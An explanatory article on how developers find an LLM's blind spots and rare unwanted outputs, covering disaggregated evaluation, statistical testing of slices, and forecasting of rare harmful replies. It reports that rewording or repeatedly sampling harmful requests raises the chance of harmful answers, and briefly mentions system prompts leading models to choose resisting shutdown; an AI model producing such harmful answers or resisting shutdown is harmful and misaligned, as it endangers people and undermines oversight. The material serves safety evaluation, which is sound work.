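# Global Understanding of Large Language Models: Finding Blind Spots, Unwanted Content and Regions of Low Accuracy

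## What developers need to know about a model as a whole

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text and responds to a written request, called a prompt, with text of its own. Developers usually summarize its performance as an average, the share of test questions it answers correctly. Global understanding is knowledge of how the model behaves across the whole range of its inputs, including which kinds of questions it does much worse on than its average and on which subjects it produces text its developers do not want. Developers get most of this knowledge by collecting many outputs, judging each one, and looking for what the bad ones have in common.

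Suppose a developer asks a model 1,000 questions and grades the answers. The model gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%. Fifty of the questions are about law and written in Bangla, and the model gets only 25 of those right. It gets 875 of the other 950 right, or 92.1%. The developer also checks for offensive text and finds it in three answers, 0.3% of the total. All three are among the 30 answers about one religious minority, so the rate for that topic is 10%.

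Nobody could learn either fact from the averages. The Bangla law questions make up 5% of the test, so the overall score would have been 87.5% if the model had got them all wrong and 92.5% if it had got them all right. An overall score of 90% is compatible with almost any accuracy on those questions. Someone could find the evidence by sorting the 1,000 graded answers by language and subject, though a few of the many possible groupings will look bad by chance.

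An output is what the model returns for one input, and older machine-learning literature calls it a prediction. The grader is the person, program or other language model that judges whether an output is wrong or unwanted. A failure case is an input whose output the grader marked as bad. A failure mode is a pattern shared by many failure cases, such as citing the law of the wrong country. A slice is a subset of inputs that share a property a person can state, such as "questions in Bangla about law". A slice is a blind spot if the model does markedly worse on it than elsewhere and the model's developers had not known this. Coverage is how much of the range of inputs a set of tests reaches. If the developer's 1,000 questions had included none in Bangla, the model would have scored a little higher and the tests would have missed the blind spot.

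### Explaining one output and understanding the model

A local explanation describes why the model gave a particular output. It might be a score for how much each word of the prompt mattered, or a small change to the prompt that would have produced a different reply. Such an explanation can be entirely correct without showing whether the same error affects two questions or two thousand.

Developers cannot learn how a model behaves overall just by asking it to explain individual outputs. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Wortman Vaughan, 2023) reprints two exchanges with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. In the first, the model translated "The doctor is here" into Portuguese with a masculine noun, explained that the masculine is usually the default, and listed "teacher" among the professions whose default form is feminine. In a new session, it translated "The teacher is here"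 with a masculine noun and again explained that the masculine is the default. Each explanation seems plausible alone, but comparing them shows that they do not describe one consistent way of choosing a gender.

The same authors distinguish functional understanding, knowledge of what a model can and cannot do, from mechanistic understanding, knowledge of the parts and processes that make it work. Global understanding is mostly functional. Researchers can also seek a global account of the mechanism, but they can list the languages in which accuracy drops without having a theory of why it drops.

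Whether a person needs functional or mechanistic knowledge of a model depends, in their view, on what the person is trying to do. Developers have to debug a model, decide whether it is ready to launch and enforce rules about its use, so they need to know how it performs on different tasks. A company that builds a product on someone else's model has to decide whether and where to use it. Often it can only send prompts and read replies, so functional knowledge is the only kind it can gather for itself. Users need to know when to rely on an answer. Mechanistic knowledge presumably matters most to people who can change the model and want to know whether a fix has addressed the cause of a problem.

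More information about a model does not always help. In an earlier experiment by Wortman Vaughan and others, showing people the inner workings of a simple linear regression (a formula that adds up weighted inputs) made them less able to detect and correct its mistakes, apparently because of information overload. A study of code-writing tools by Liao, Wortman Vaughan and collaborators found that people wanted explanations mainly to write better prompts. Part of what they wanted was a general sense of which prompts would work.

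### The developer's questions

A developer about to release a model wants to know where it is less accurate and where it produces unwanted content, meaning hate, harassment, sexual material or anything else the developer does not want produced. These are separate questions because a wrong date is inaccurate without being offensive, while an accurate summary of a racist pamphlet may still be unwanted.

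The developer also needs to know how often each fault happens in use, which can't be learned from the test alone. In the example, 3% of the test answers concerned the religious minority. If only one real request in 1,000 touches that subject, and 10% of the answers to those requests are offensive, as on the test, then one answer in 10,000 is offensive overall, a thirtieth of the rate on the test. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would still produce 10,000 offensive answers daily. The prevalence of a behaviour is the share of outputs in a given population that show it, so a prevalence figure is hard to interpret unless the population is stated.

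Finally, the developer has to decide whether to retrain the model, filter its outputs, warn users, or rule out certain uses. Nearly all of these options require knowing which inputs are affected. An engineer can easily build a filter for one subject, but not if they know only that 0.3% of answers are offensive.

### Reporting results by group

The established remedy for misleading averages is disaggregated evaluation, which Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, define as assessing and reporting a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Other industries have similar practices. In 1998, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring drug companies to break down clinical trial results by age, race and gender. In AI, disaggregated evaluations have found that five commercial speech-recognition systems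 made many more word errors for Black speakers than for white ones, and that six systems for recognising household objects were substantially less accurate on photographs from lower-income countries and households.

Developers also need to know how a model performs on combinations of groups. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, as factory workers. But the secretaries were white women and the factory workers were Black men. Similarly, a model can do tolerably on Bangla and on law but badly on law in Bangla. The Gender Shades study found that three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph had higher error rates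 for women with darker skin than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall.

Mitchell and colleagues proposed that every released model come with a model card, a one- to two-page document. The card states what the model should and shouldn't be used for, which factors might affect its performance, what data its developers tested it on, and how it scored for each group and combination of groups. They wanted this because systematic errors were being discovered only after models were in use, when the people affected complained. The factors include conditions such as camera and lighting as well as groups of people, so a language model's card could easily cover languages and subjects too.

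One of the paper's two sample cards covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. The test inserted identity terms into template sentences and measured how well the classifier separated toxic sentences from non-toxic ones for each term. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "gay", "lesbian" and "homosexual", which matched what some users had already reported. Version 5, after the team had worked on the problem, performed much more evenly across terms. Breaking down the results by term could have led the team to fix the problem before users complained. According to the card, the synthetic test covers only a small set of very specific comments.

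Disaggregated evaluation requires someone to choose the groups in advance, so it can miss blind spots, which are by definition groups they did not know to check. Mitchell and colleagues recognized this limit and suggested further research on discovering groups automatically. Barocas and colleagues also caution that a confirmatory evaluation has to state its hypothesis beforehand and account for everything else that might affect performance, which is hard. They regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory.

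Developers of general-purpose models have not always gone even this far. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct what the developers of three models had tested. The documentation for OLMo 2, an open model, gave safety as a single average over six datasets, so a reader could not see separate results for toxicity, bias and invented facts. The 0.3% figure has the same problem. Qwen3's release post claimed training in 119 languages but did not make clear which of them had been evaluated, and Dhar and colleagues had to work through the cited benchmarks to arrive at a list of 63. Google's documentation for Gemini 2.0 Flash listed the languages the model had been "trained to work on", also without making clear which had been evaluated. Three models from 2024 and 2025 are a small sample, but the missing information is basic.

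Some current documentation does better on language. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores by language for four of its current Claude models on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge available in 42 languages. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score, so a developer can see where a model does worse than in English. Scores by language still can't show a weakness in just one subject within a language, and Anthropic advises readers to test the languages that matter to them.

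### What product designers looked for and could not find

In *Designerly Understanding*, Liao, Subramonyam and colleagues (2023) studied what people who build on a model want from its documentation. They interviewed 23 practitioners (17 designers, three user researchers and three product managers) for about an hour each. Each participant had to imagine working for a social media company whose users share articles they have not understood, and to design a feature around an existing model that summarises articles by extracting their key sentences. Participants had up to 25 minutes for the task and were given a version of the model's real documentation and 20 articles with the model's summaries.

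Only five of the 23 participants said they understood the model well. According to the documentation, the model was less accurate on conversations and on text extracted from lists, tables and charts. Participants wanted to know whether length, genre and style also affected accuracy, and by how much. Six asked for evaluation results, mostly broken down by such factors; one wanted to know which topics the model handled poorly, to avoid summarising articles about them. Six participants wanted a confidence score so that they could block poor summaries.

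The two most common requests were for an explanation of how the model chose its sentences, from 13 participants, and for information about its training data, from 12. The purpose of both requests was often to predict which kinds of articles the model would handle badly. One participant reasoned that if the model looked for very definitive sentences, it would not work for an opinion piece. Others hoped to infer its weaknesses from the training data. A table of accuracy by genre would have served many of these participants better.

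Without such a table, eight participants tried to find weak spots by looking through example summaries from different categories. The 20 articles covered several genres, so each genre had only a handful of examples, too few to support much of a conclusion. Of the six participants with the least experience designing for AI, five did not examine several examples, compared with two of the other 17. Three of the six said they understood the model well, compared with two of the 17. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the worry that people feel informed after seeing one good output.

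Knowing where the model fails changed what participants built. Nine of them made what Liao and colleagues call conditional designs, which treat different inputs or outputs differently. For example, a design might summarise only longer articles or let users turn the feature off for certain kinds of article. One participant decided to ignore a poor summary of a travel article because misinformation about travel seemed less serious.

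The tallies of requests need careful interpretation. The documentation left out the more technical parts of a model card, and the interviewers showed participants a list of the missing parts and asked whether they wanted them, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most participants also worked for one large company. The researchers wanted a task that people could manage in the time available, so they used a model much narrower than a chatbot. The same people would probably have been more confused by a general-purpose model.

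### Why a language model is harder to survey than a classifier

The other sample card by Mitchell and colleagues describes a program that classifies photographs of faces as smiling or not smiling. Because the program has one kind of input and two possible outputs, almost all a developer needs to do is run it on labeled photographs and count each type of error for each group.

A language model has an unlimited number of possible inputs. A test with 50 questions for every pairing of 42 languages and 50 subjects would need 105,000 questions, and it would still not account for length, tone, spelling mistakes or earlier messages in the conversation. There is also no settled list of the model's uses. Liao and Wortman Vaughan point out that even a model's creators cannot fully anticipate its capabilities until they see how it responds to a given input, and that even basic details for a model card,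 such as the possible inputs and outputs and how inputs map to outputs, are hard to specify. Any test therefore covers only part of the model's behavior, and it is difficult to estimate how much.

A model can also give different outputs for the same prompt, because most systems choose each next word partly at random. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model will be correct the next time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related prompts, all easy for people (one asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them), and ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. If each prompt in a family were run four times, the researchers estimated that these five models would get all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time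 on average.

The drop is smaller than it would be if errors were independent. A model with an independent 3% chance of failing each attempt would answer all 16 attempts correctly only about 61% of the time (0.97 to the power of 16). So the errors are concentrated on particular prompts. They are also concentrated by type, with 73% of the wrong answers involving visual perception. This concentration makes it possible to find blind spots, which would not exist if errors were spread evenly over all inputs. The rates do not carry over to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model had failed.

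Developers also have to decide what counts as an error. The outputs are free text, and a reply can be mostly right but wrong in a detail, or answer a question on which reasonable people differ. Exact comparison with a stored answer works for little besides multiple-choice tests, so developers turn to people, who are slow and expensive, or to another language model, which makes its own mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used a model as grader and gave it a reference answer or a list of criteria for every prompt. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged 3% as possibly correct. People typically solve those questions in about a minute. A page of legal advice in Bangla is harder to grade, because the developer first has to find a grader who knows the law and reads the language.

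## What a finite sample of outputs can show

Lift is the error rate inside a slice minus the error rate outside it. In the example of 1,000 graded answers, the model got half of the 50 Bangla law questions wrong and 7.9% of the others, so the Bangla law slice has a lift of 42.1 percentage points. A negative lift means the model does better on the slice than elsewhere.

Chance alone can produce a lift. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of getting any question wrong, whatever the subject. On a slice of 50 questions it will make five errors on average, but about 12% of the time it will make eight or more, an observed error rate of at least 16%. On a slice of ten questions it will make three or more errors about 7% of the time. Chance would essentially never produce 25 errors in 50, so the developer can be confident that the model's weakness on Bangla law is real, but most suspicious slices are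 less clear.

*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content-moderation system, illustrates this problem. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 safe items in no identifiable language (16.7%) and 4 of 46 safe items in English (8.7%). The first rate is nearly twice the second, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 45%, and one more or one fewer error would have changed the rate by eight percentage points. With groups this small, a standard significance test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is about 36 to 41 points.

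### Looking at many slices

By convention, a difference is statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. A developer who tests one harmless slice in this way has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the developer tests 40 independent slices, all of them harmless, the chance of no false alarm is 0.95 to the power of 40, or 13%. So there is an 87% chance of at least one, and on average there will be two. Four subjects in ten languages already make 40 slices. (Real slices often overlap, which changes the 87% but not the average of two.)

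Searching for the worst slice also exaggerates how bad it is. The largest lift is usually due partly to chance and partly to real difficulty, so it tends to shrink when the developer tries new questions from that slice.

A permutation test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a pattern as strong as the one observed. Suppose a model gets 8 of 20 questions wrong, and 5 of the errors fall among the 6 questions that contain a table. The error rate is 83% with a table and 21% without, a lift of 62 percentage points. The developer keeps the errors fixed, randomly reassigns the six "table" labels among the 20 questions, and computes the lift again. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a lift at least as large as the real one, in either direction. With this few questions, the developer can compute the p-value exactly instead of shuffling. There are 38,760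 ways to choose six questions out of 20, and 700 of them include five or more of the errors, so the p-value is 0.018.

The test assumes that, if tables make no difference, every question was equally likely to be answered wrongly. That assumption fails when answers come in related groups, such as answers to ten questions about one passage or six answers to the same prompt. The software library *evalci* (2026), which compares models, estimates uncertainty in such cases by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

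A p-value of 0.018 is fair evidence if the developer suspected tables from the start, but much weaker evidence if tables were one of 40 properties tested. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accounts for the number of tests. The developer chooses a tolerable share of false findings, q, and sorts the p-values of all L properties from smallest to largest. The limit for the r-th smallest p-value is rq/L. The developer finds the largest p-value within its limit, then reports that property and every property with a smaller p-value.

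With ten properties and q = 10%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.034 and 0.038, and all the others are over their limits, the developer reports four properties. The third is over its limit of 0.03, but it is reported because the fourth is under 0.04. With 40 properties the first limit is only 0.0025, so the table result would be reported only if at least seven other properties also had small p-values. Under certain assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, the procedure keeps the share of findings that are false, averaged over many audits, at or below q.

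The count has to include every property the developer looked at. *evalci* corrects for all the comparisons in a run, so a user cannot improve the result by leaving out the uninteresting ones.

A holdout check is simpler. The developer sets some questions aside, searches the rest for bad slices, and then computes the lift of each chosen slice on the questions set aside. Luck that made a slice look bad in the search does not affect its lift on the holdout questions. The check works only if the developer has not used the holdout answers to define or choose the slices. It also leaves fewer questions for the search.

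### An audit with planted difficulty

In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) combined shuffling with a holdout check in a procedure named JANUS and tested it on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They wrote 160 questions, each asking for a renewal code hidden in a packet of linked tables. In some packets one table linked the project directly to its code, while in others the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. They also varied four other features, such as whether similar names appeared in other rows, and defined five combinations of features, which gave ten candidate properties in total.

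They used 80 questions to search for patterns and 80 as the holdout set. To set a threshold for the search, they made 200 decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the questions, so that it marks out a slice of the same size with no connection to the errors. If a certain lift is large enough for D of the K decoys and R of the L real properties to reach it, the estimated share of false findings at that threshold is

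(L/K) × D / R.

Suppose 12 of the 200 decoys and 6 of the 10 real properties reach a threshold. The decoys pass at a rate of 6%, so about 0.6 of the 10 real properties would be expected to pass by chance, which is 10% of the 6 that passed. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimated share is 10% or less. A property that passes must then show a lift of at least ten points in the same direction on the holdout set.

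The model answered 102 of the 160 questions correctly. Its error rate was 65% on the long chains and 7.5% on the short ones. Even this large difference shrank, from 67 percentage points in the search half to 48 in the holdout half. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns. Five were the long chain itself and four combinations that included it, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower error rate when the needed rows were near the ends of their tables (22.5% against 50%), which the researchers treat as a peculiarity of this experiment.

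In several of the long-chain errors, the model returned the code of the vendor or the subsidiary, as if it had stopped partway through the chain. A developer could use that information. But the researchers had included the long chains to make the questions harder, so the result shows that JANUS can recover a large effect its users already expected. It is much weaker evidence that JANUS would find an unknown effect.

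They then tried two public benchmarks where nobody knew in advance what the tests should find. On MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, the model got 84 of 150 right. On LongBench v2, which tests understanding of long documents, it got 56 of 115. None of the seven properties tested on MuSiQue or the 41 tested on LongBench v2 passed. SliceLine, an algorithm that proposes slices, did find a group of LongBench v2 questions with an error rate of 93%, which many developers would have taken seriously.

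A side analysis of the LongBench answers shows why large differences found in a sample call for caution. In the half of the data used for the search, 20 of 34 candidate properties were associated with an error rate at least ten points higher or lower. Only one of the 20, a high density of names, had a p-value below 0.05. Questions with this property had an error rate 36 points lower than the others (p = 0.008). After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for 34 tests, the p-value was 0.28, and on the holdout set the difference was five points.

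### What the audit would have missed

The decoys were unnecessary. Repantis and colleagues ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the same data with q = 10% and the same holdout check, and it found the same six patterns in the controlled questions and none on the benchmarks. To measure how often each method gives false alarms, they shuffled the model's errors among the questions 50,000 times, so any remaining pattern was due to chance. JANUS confirmed these chance patterns more often than Benjamini–Hochberg in all three audits.

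They also simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property did raise the error rate. An audit's power is its probability of detecting such an effect.

| Audit | Questions | Properties tested | Patterns confirmed | False alarms, JANUS | False alarms, Benjamini–Hochberg | Chance JANUS confirms a true 15-point difference | True difference needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
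| Controlled tables | 160 | 10 | 6 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 8.7% | 36–37 points |
| MuSiQue | 150 | 7 | 0 | 2.6% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 36–37 points |
| LongBench v2 | 115 | 41 | 0 | 8.5% | 1.4% | 3.8% | 46–47 points |

The false alarms on LongBench come partly from having only 100 decoys for 41 properties. With so few, every decoy can easily fall short of a lift that luck could still produce, and the estimated share of false findings is then zero. With 1,000 decoys, the rate of false confirmations fell from 8.4% to 3.7%, but this is still higher than with the standard method, so a developer might as well use that.

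The power figures matter more, because they apply to almost any audit of this size. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had an error rate of 40% on most MuSiQue questions and 55% on long ones, this audit would have missed the difference nine times in ten. The finding of no confirmed patterns is therefore compatible with large faults and does not show that the model is free of them. The simulation also made detection easier than it usually is, because it assumed that the slice contained half of the questions, and most blind spots are smaller.

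Suppose a model's error rate is 10% outside a slice and 20% inside it, and the developer knows the outside rate well. A single test at the 5% level then needs about 86 questions in the slice for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the developer tests 40 slices and corrects for this by dividing the 5% among them, a simple and rather strict method, each slice needs about 170 questions. The 50 questions per pairing of language and subject considered earlier would be too few in either case, even though that test already had 105,000 questions in total.

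A small audit can also give different results depending on which questions fall in which half. Repantis and colleagues repeated the split 200 times on the same answers. They confirmed the long chain every time, but they confirmed one of the combinations only 132 times.

### When no failure has turned up

A developer can only sort errors that appear in the sample. The sample may contain no examples of the worst kinds of unwanted content, and the developer then needs to work out how common they could still be.

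If each output has a probability p of being bad, and the outputs are independent, the chance that n outputs in a row are all clean is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p (logarithms here and below are natural), which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean sample of n would occur less than 5% of the time.

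A developer who finds nothing offensive in 1,000 answers can conclude that the rate is probably below 0.3%. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows up to 300,000 offensive answers. To conclude that the rate is probably below one in a million, the developer would need three million clean answers, each graded by a person or program that does not miss offensive text.

The bound is even weaker for a single slice. In the running example, three of the 30 answers about one religious minority were offensive. Suppose the test also contained 30 answers about another minority, none offensive. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% for the second group, the same as the rate observed for the first, so the developer has no good reason yet to think that the model treats the two groups differently.

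### Forecasting from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each output was bad. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the model produces the unwanted behaviour in response to a given query, called the query's elicitation probability, p. A developer can estimate p by asking the same question many times. If the behaviour consists of one particular text, the developer can also compute p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. A query with p = 1% will probably look harmless if the developer tries it once, but it is 10,000 times as likely to produce the behaviour as one with p = 0.0001%.

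Such near misses are common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several safety-trained open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced a single reply by choosing the most likely word at every step. When it produced 10,000 random replies to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

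Jones and colleagues want to know how large p will be for the worst query in a deployment, given a much smaller test. They convert each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p and spreads very small probabilities out along a scale. Then they look at the highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions log S is close to a straight line far out in the tail:

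log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The score Q that one query in n exceeds satisfies log(1/n) = aQ + b, so

Q = −(log n + b)/a.

The paper's formula has log n − b instead of log n + b, but the minus sign does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the version above.

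Suppose that in a test of a few thousand queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in n adds 0.405 to the score. Extrapolating over two more tenfold increases gives a score of −0.72 for one query in 100,000, and undoing the two logarithms gives p = 13%. Equivalently, −log p falls by a third at each step, from 6.91 to 4.61, 3.07 and then 2.05. With the sign as printed, the formula would have given 99%.

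The forecast can predict several quantities. The simplest is the worst-query risk, the largest p among n queries. Another is the number of queries in a deployment with a p above some threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behaviour frequency. A third is the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one bad output appears when the model answers each of the n queries once. The aggregate risk can be high even when every p is tiny. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a p of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one bad output is 63%.

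### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model generate as many as 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probability that Claude models from 2024 would reply with one fixed sentence containing the information. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. They compared these forecasts with a simpler one that assumes a normal distribution of scores (the log-normal baseline).

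The tail method's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is. The tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time and the baseline 72% of the time.

According to the paper's introduction, 86% of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 came within one order of magnitude of the "true risk", but the introduction does not specify which kind of risk this is. In the results, the share is 72% for worst-query risk. If that share covers the same forecasts as the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

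For behaviour frequency, the tail method's average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline. A modest error in estimating the highest scores leads to a very large error in estimating how many queries will cross a threshold.

One fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for a harmful answer, since a model can convey the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 replies per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that a useful answer would contain. In some cases, no request in the test succeeded more than half the time but some request in the larger set did, and the forecast correctly predicted this in 75% of them. They also tested 100,000 ordinary system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, to see whether any would lead it to choose an answer such as resisting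 shutdown on a two-option multiple-choice question. The average error was only 0.06 orders of magnitude, but that format keeps many probabilities fairly large, which makes errors of several orders of magnitude much less likely.

The longest forecasts covered a deployment with about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the trend would continue to billions of queries, but nobody has the data to check this.

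Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real users' requests. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to the highest of 250 scores and used it to predict the worst of 2,050 other prompts. The prediction was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

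Their analysis of the errors suggests why the two sets of results differ. With only ten points to fit, noise tends to make the forecast too high, which fits the earlier work, where most forecasts were too high. But the forecast will be too low if scores in the far tail rise faster than the line, or if the test is missing a dangerous kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests about a substance from one instruction, so those requests probably resembled each other more than prompts from thousands of strangers would. Developers should trust the method most for large numbers of similar inputs.

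### Estimating small probabilities more cheaply

Measuring p by repetition takes many samples when p is small. If the true value is one in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 replies will contain no failures more than a third of the time. Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to produce a less safe version of it, sample replies from that version, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. They could match brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, instead sample from the original model and, partway through, shift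 effort to the unfinished replies that seem most likely to end badly.

Angell and colleagues used estimates that take less compute to check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to trick the target model. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. A developer who tests only one phrasing of a question therefore learns rather little about how the model responds to other phrasings.

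They also used these estimates to forecast the worst case among unseen queries, and the forecasts were good. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every request must have had some versions among the tested queries and others among the unseen ones. Forecasting for these is easier than forecasting for new requests.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a narrower question whose answer they could measure. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words or of Python code, and asked how often such an input would make a small model choose a particular token (a word or piece of a word) next. The model always chose its most likely token, so only the input was random, whereas an elicitation probability describes the randomness in the replies to one query. They picked tokens with true probabilities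 between one in a billion and one in 100,000, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. By the rule of three, finding no hits in that many runs would put the probability below about one in 22,000, which was already true of every token in the test.

In two of their methods, Wu and Hilton used importance sampling on the inputs, favouring those that made the target token more likely and then correcting for that bias. In another, they recorded the model's internal state on each of 65,536 random inputs, just before it chose a token, and split each state into two parts. They then paired every first part with every second part to make 4.3 billion artificial states, and counted how many would lead to the target token, without searching for an actual input that did.

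Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the recombined states, and both did better than plain sampling. But importance sampling requires finding at least some inputs that trigger the output, which is not always feasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can reverse to find an input. We can still estimate how common a given code is by treating the codes as random.

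In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs and found weaker support for the ranking. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Recombining states never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates tended to be too high because the two parts of a state are not really independent.

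Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be split into six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method's estimates were closer to the truth overall but more scattered. Which method scored best depended on how heavily Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates. When the penalty was heavy, a tendency to overestimate became an advantage. A developer worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

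These laboratory results come from models with one, two or four layers, and the inputs were mostly gibberish. A developer worried about a single token could also block it. Nobody has yet used this approach to estimate how often a current chatbot would do something that takes a paragraph to describe.

### Kinds of input that nobody sampled

Every calculation in this section describes the population from which the developer drew the sample. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is of an unusual kind that the model handles badly. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment that handles a million requests will receive about 100.

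Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better forecasting formula would not solve this. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no method that uses only the common inputs can predict the scores on the rare kind. They also prove that a test population and a deployment population can be almost identical by two standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. They propose training the model until its worst cases match the forecast. In an experiment with a secret password, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, but the training had to include the rare kind of input.

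The same limit applies to slices. Repantis and colleagues could confirm only patterns on their list of properties. Past use helps testers choose what to test, and forecasts from replayed conversations start from real requests. But people change what they ask as models improve, and those who want harmful output adapt to the model's refusals.

A developer who collected a million answers to English questions and found none offensive could conclude from the rule of three that fewer than three in a million such answers are offensive. Those answers would give no bound on the rate of offensive answers to questions in Bangla.

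## Grouping errors automatically: tests with planted faults and with people

A developer can sort 1,000 graded answers by language and subject only if someone has labeled each question with both. Slice discovery algorithms are for developers who have graded answers without these labels. They search for subsets that have a high error rate and are coherent, meaning that a person can say in a few words what the members have in common. It is hard to meet both conditions at once, since any set of wrong answers has a high error rate and any topic is coherent.

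Most of these algorithms began with image classifiers, programs that assign a photograph to one of a fixed set of categories. Image researchers built models whose blind spots they knew completely and counted how many the algorithms found, which nobody can easily do with a chatbot. The algorithms' scores from 2022 and 2023 are now dated and are weak evidence of how well anyone could audit a current chatbot.

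### How the algorithms form groups

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained network computes for an input. Similar inputs get similar lists, so we can picture each input as a point in space, close to the points for similar inputs. If questions about law in Bangla lie close together and the model gets many of them wrong, an algorithm can find the cluster without labels for language or subject.

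Ordinary clustering takes no account of errors. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, built them in. Domino embeds each image with CLIP, a network that places images and text in the same space, and assumes that every image comes from one of several hidden slices. Within slice j, the embeddings z scatter around a centre in a bell-shaped cloud, and the true labels y and the model's predicted labels ŷ each occur in fixed proportions. Domino then looks for the slices that maximise

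Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much weight the method gives to errors. At γ = 0 the last two factors equal 1, and the method groups images purely by resemblance. At large γ it groups images that share the same true and predicted labels, whatever they look like. Eyuboglu and colleagues give the example of a program for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to rely on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. A useful slice would contain X-rays that show a collapsed lung but no drain and that the program classified as normal.

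Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can propose a name for each slice. It takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common category, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference.

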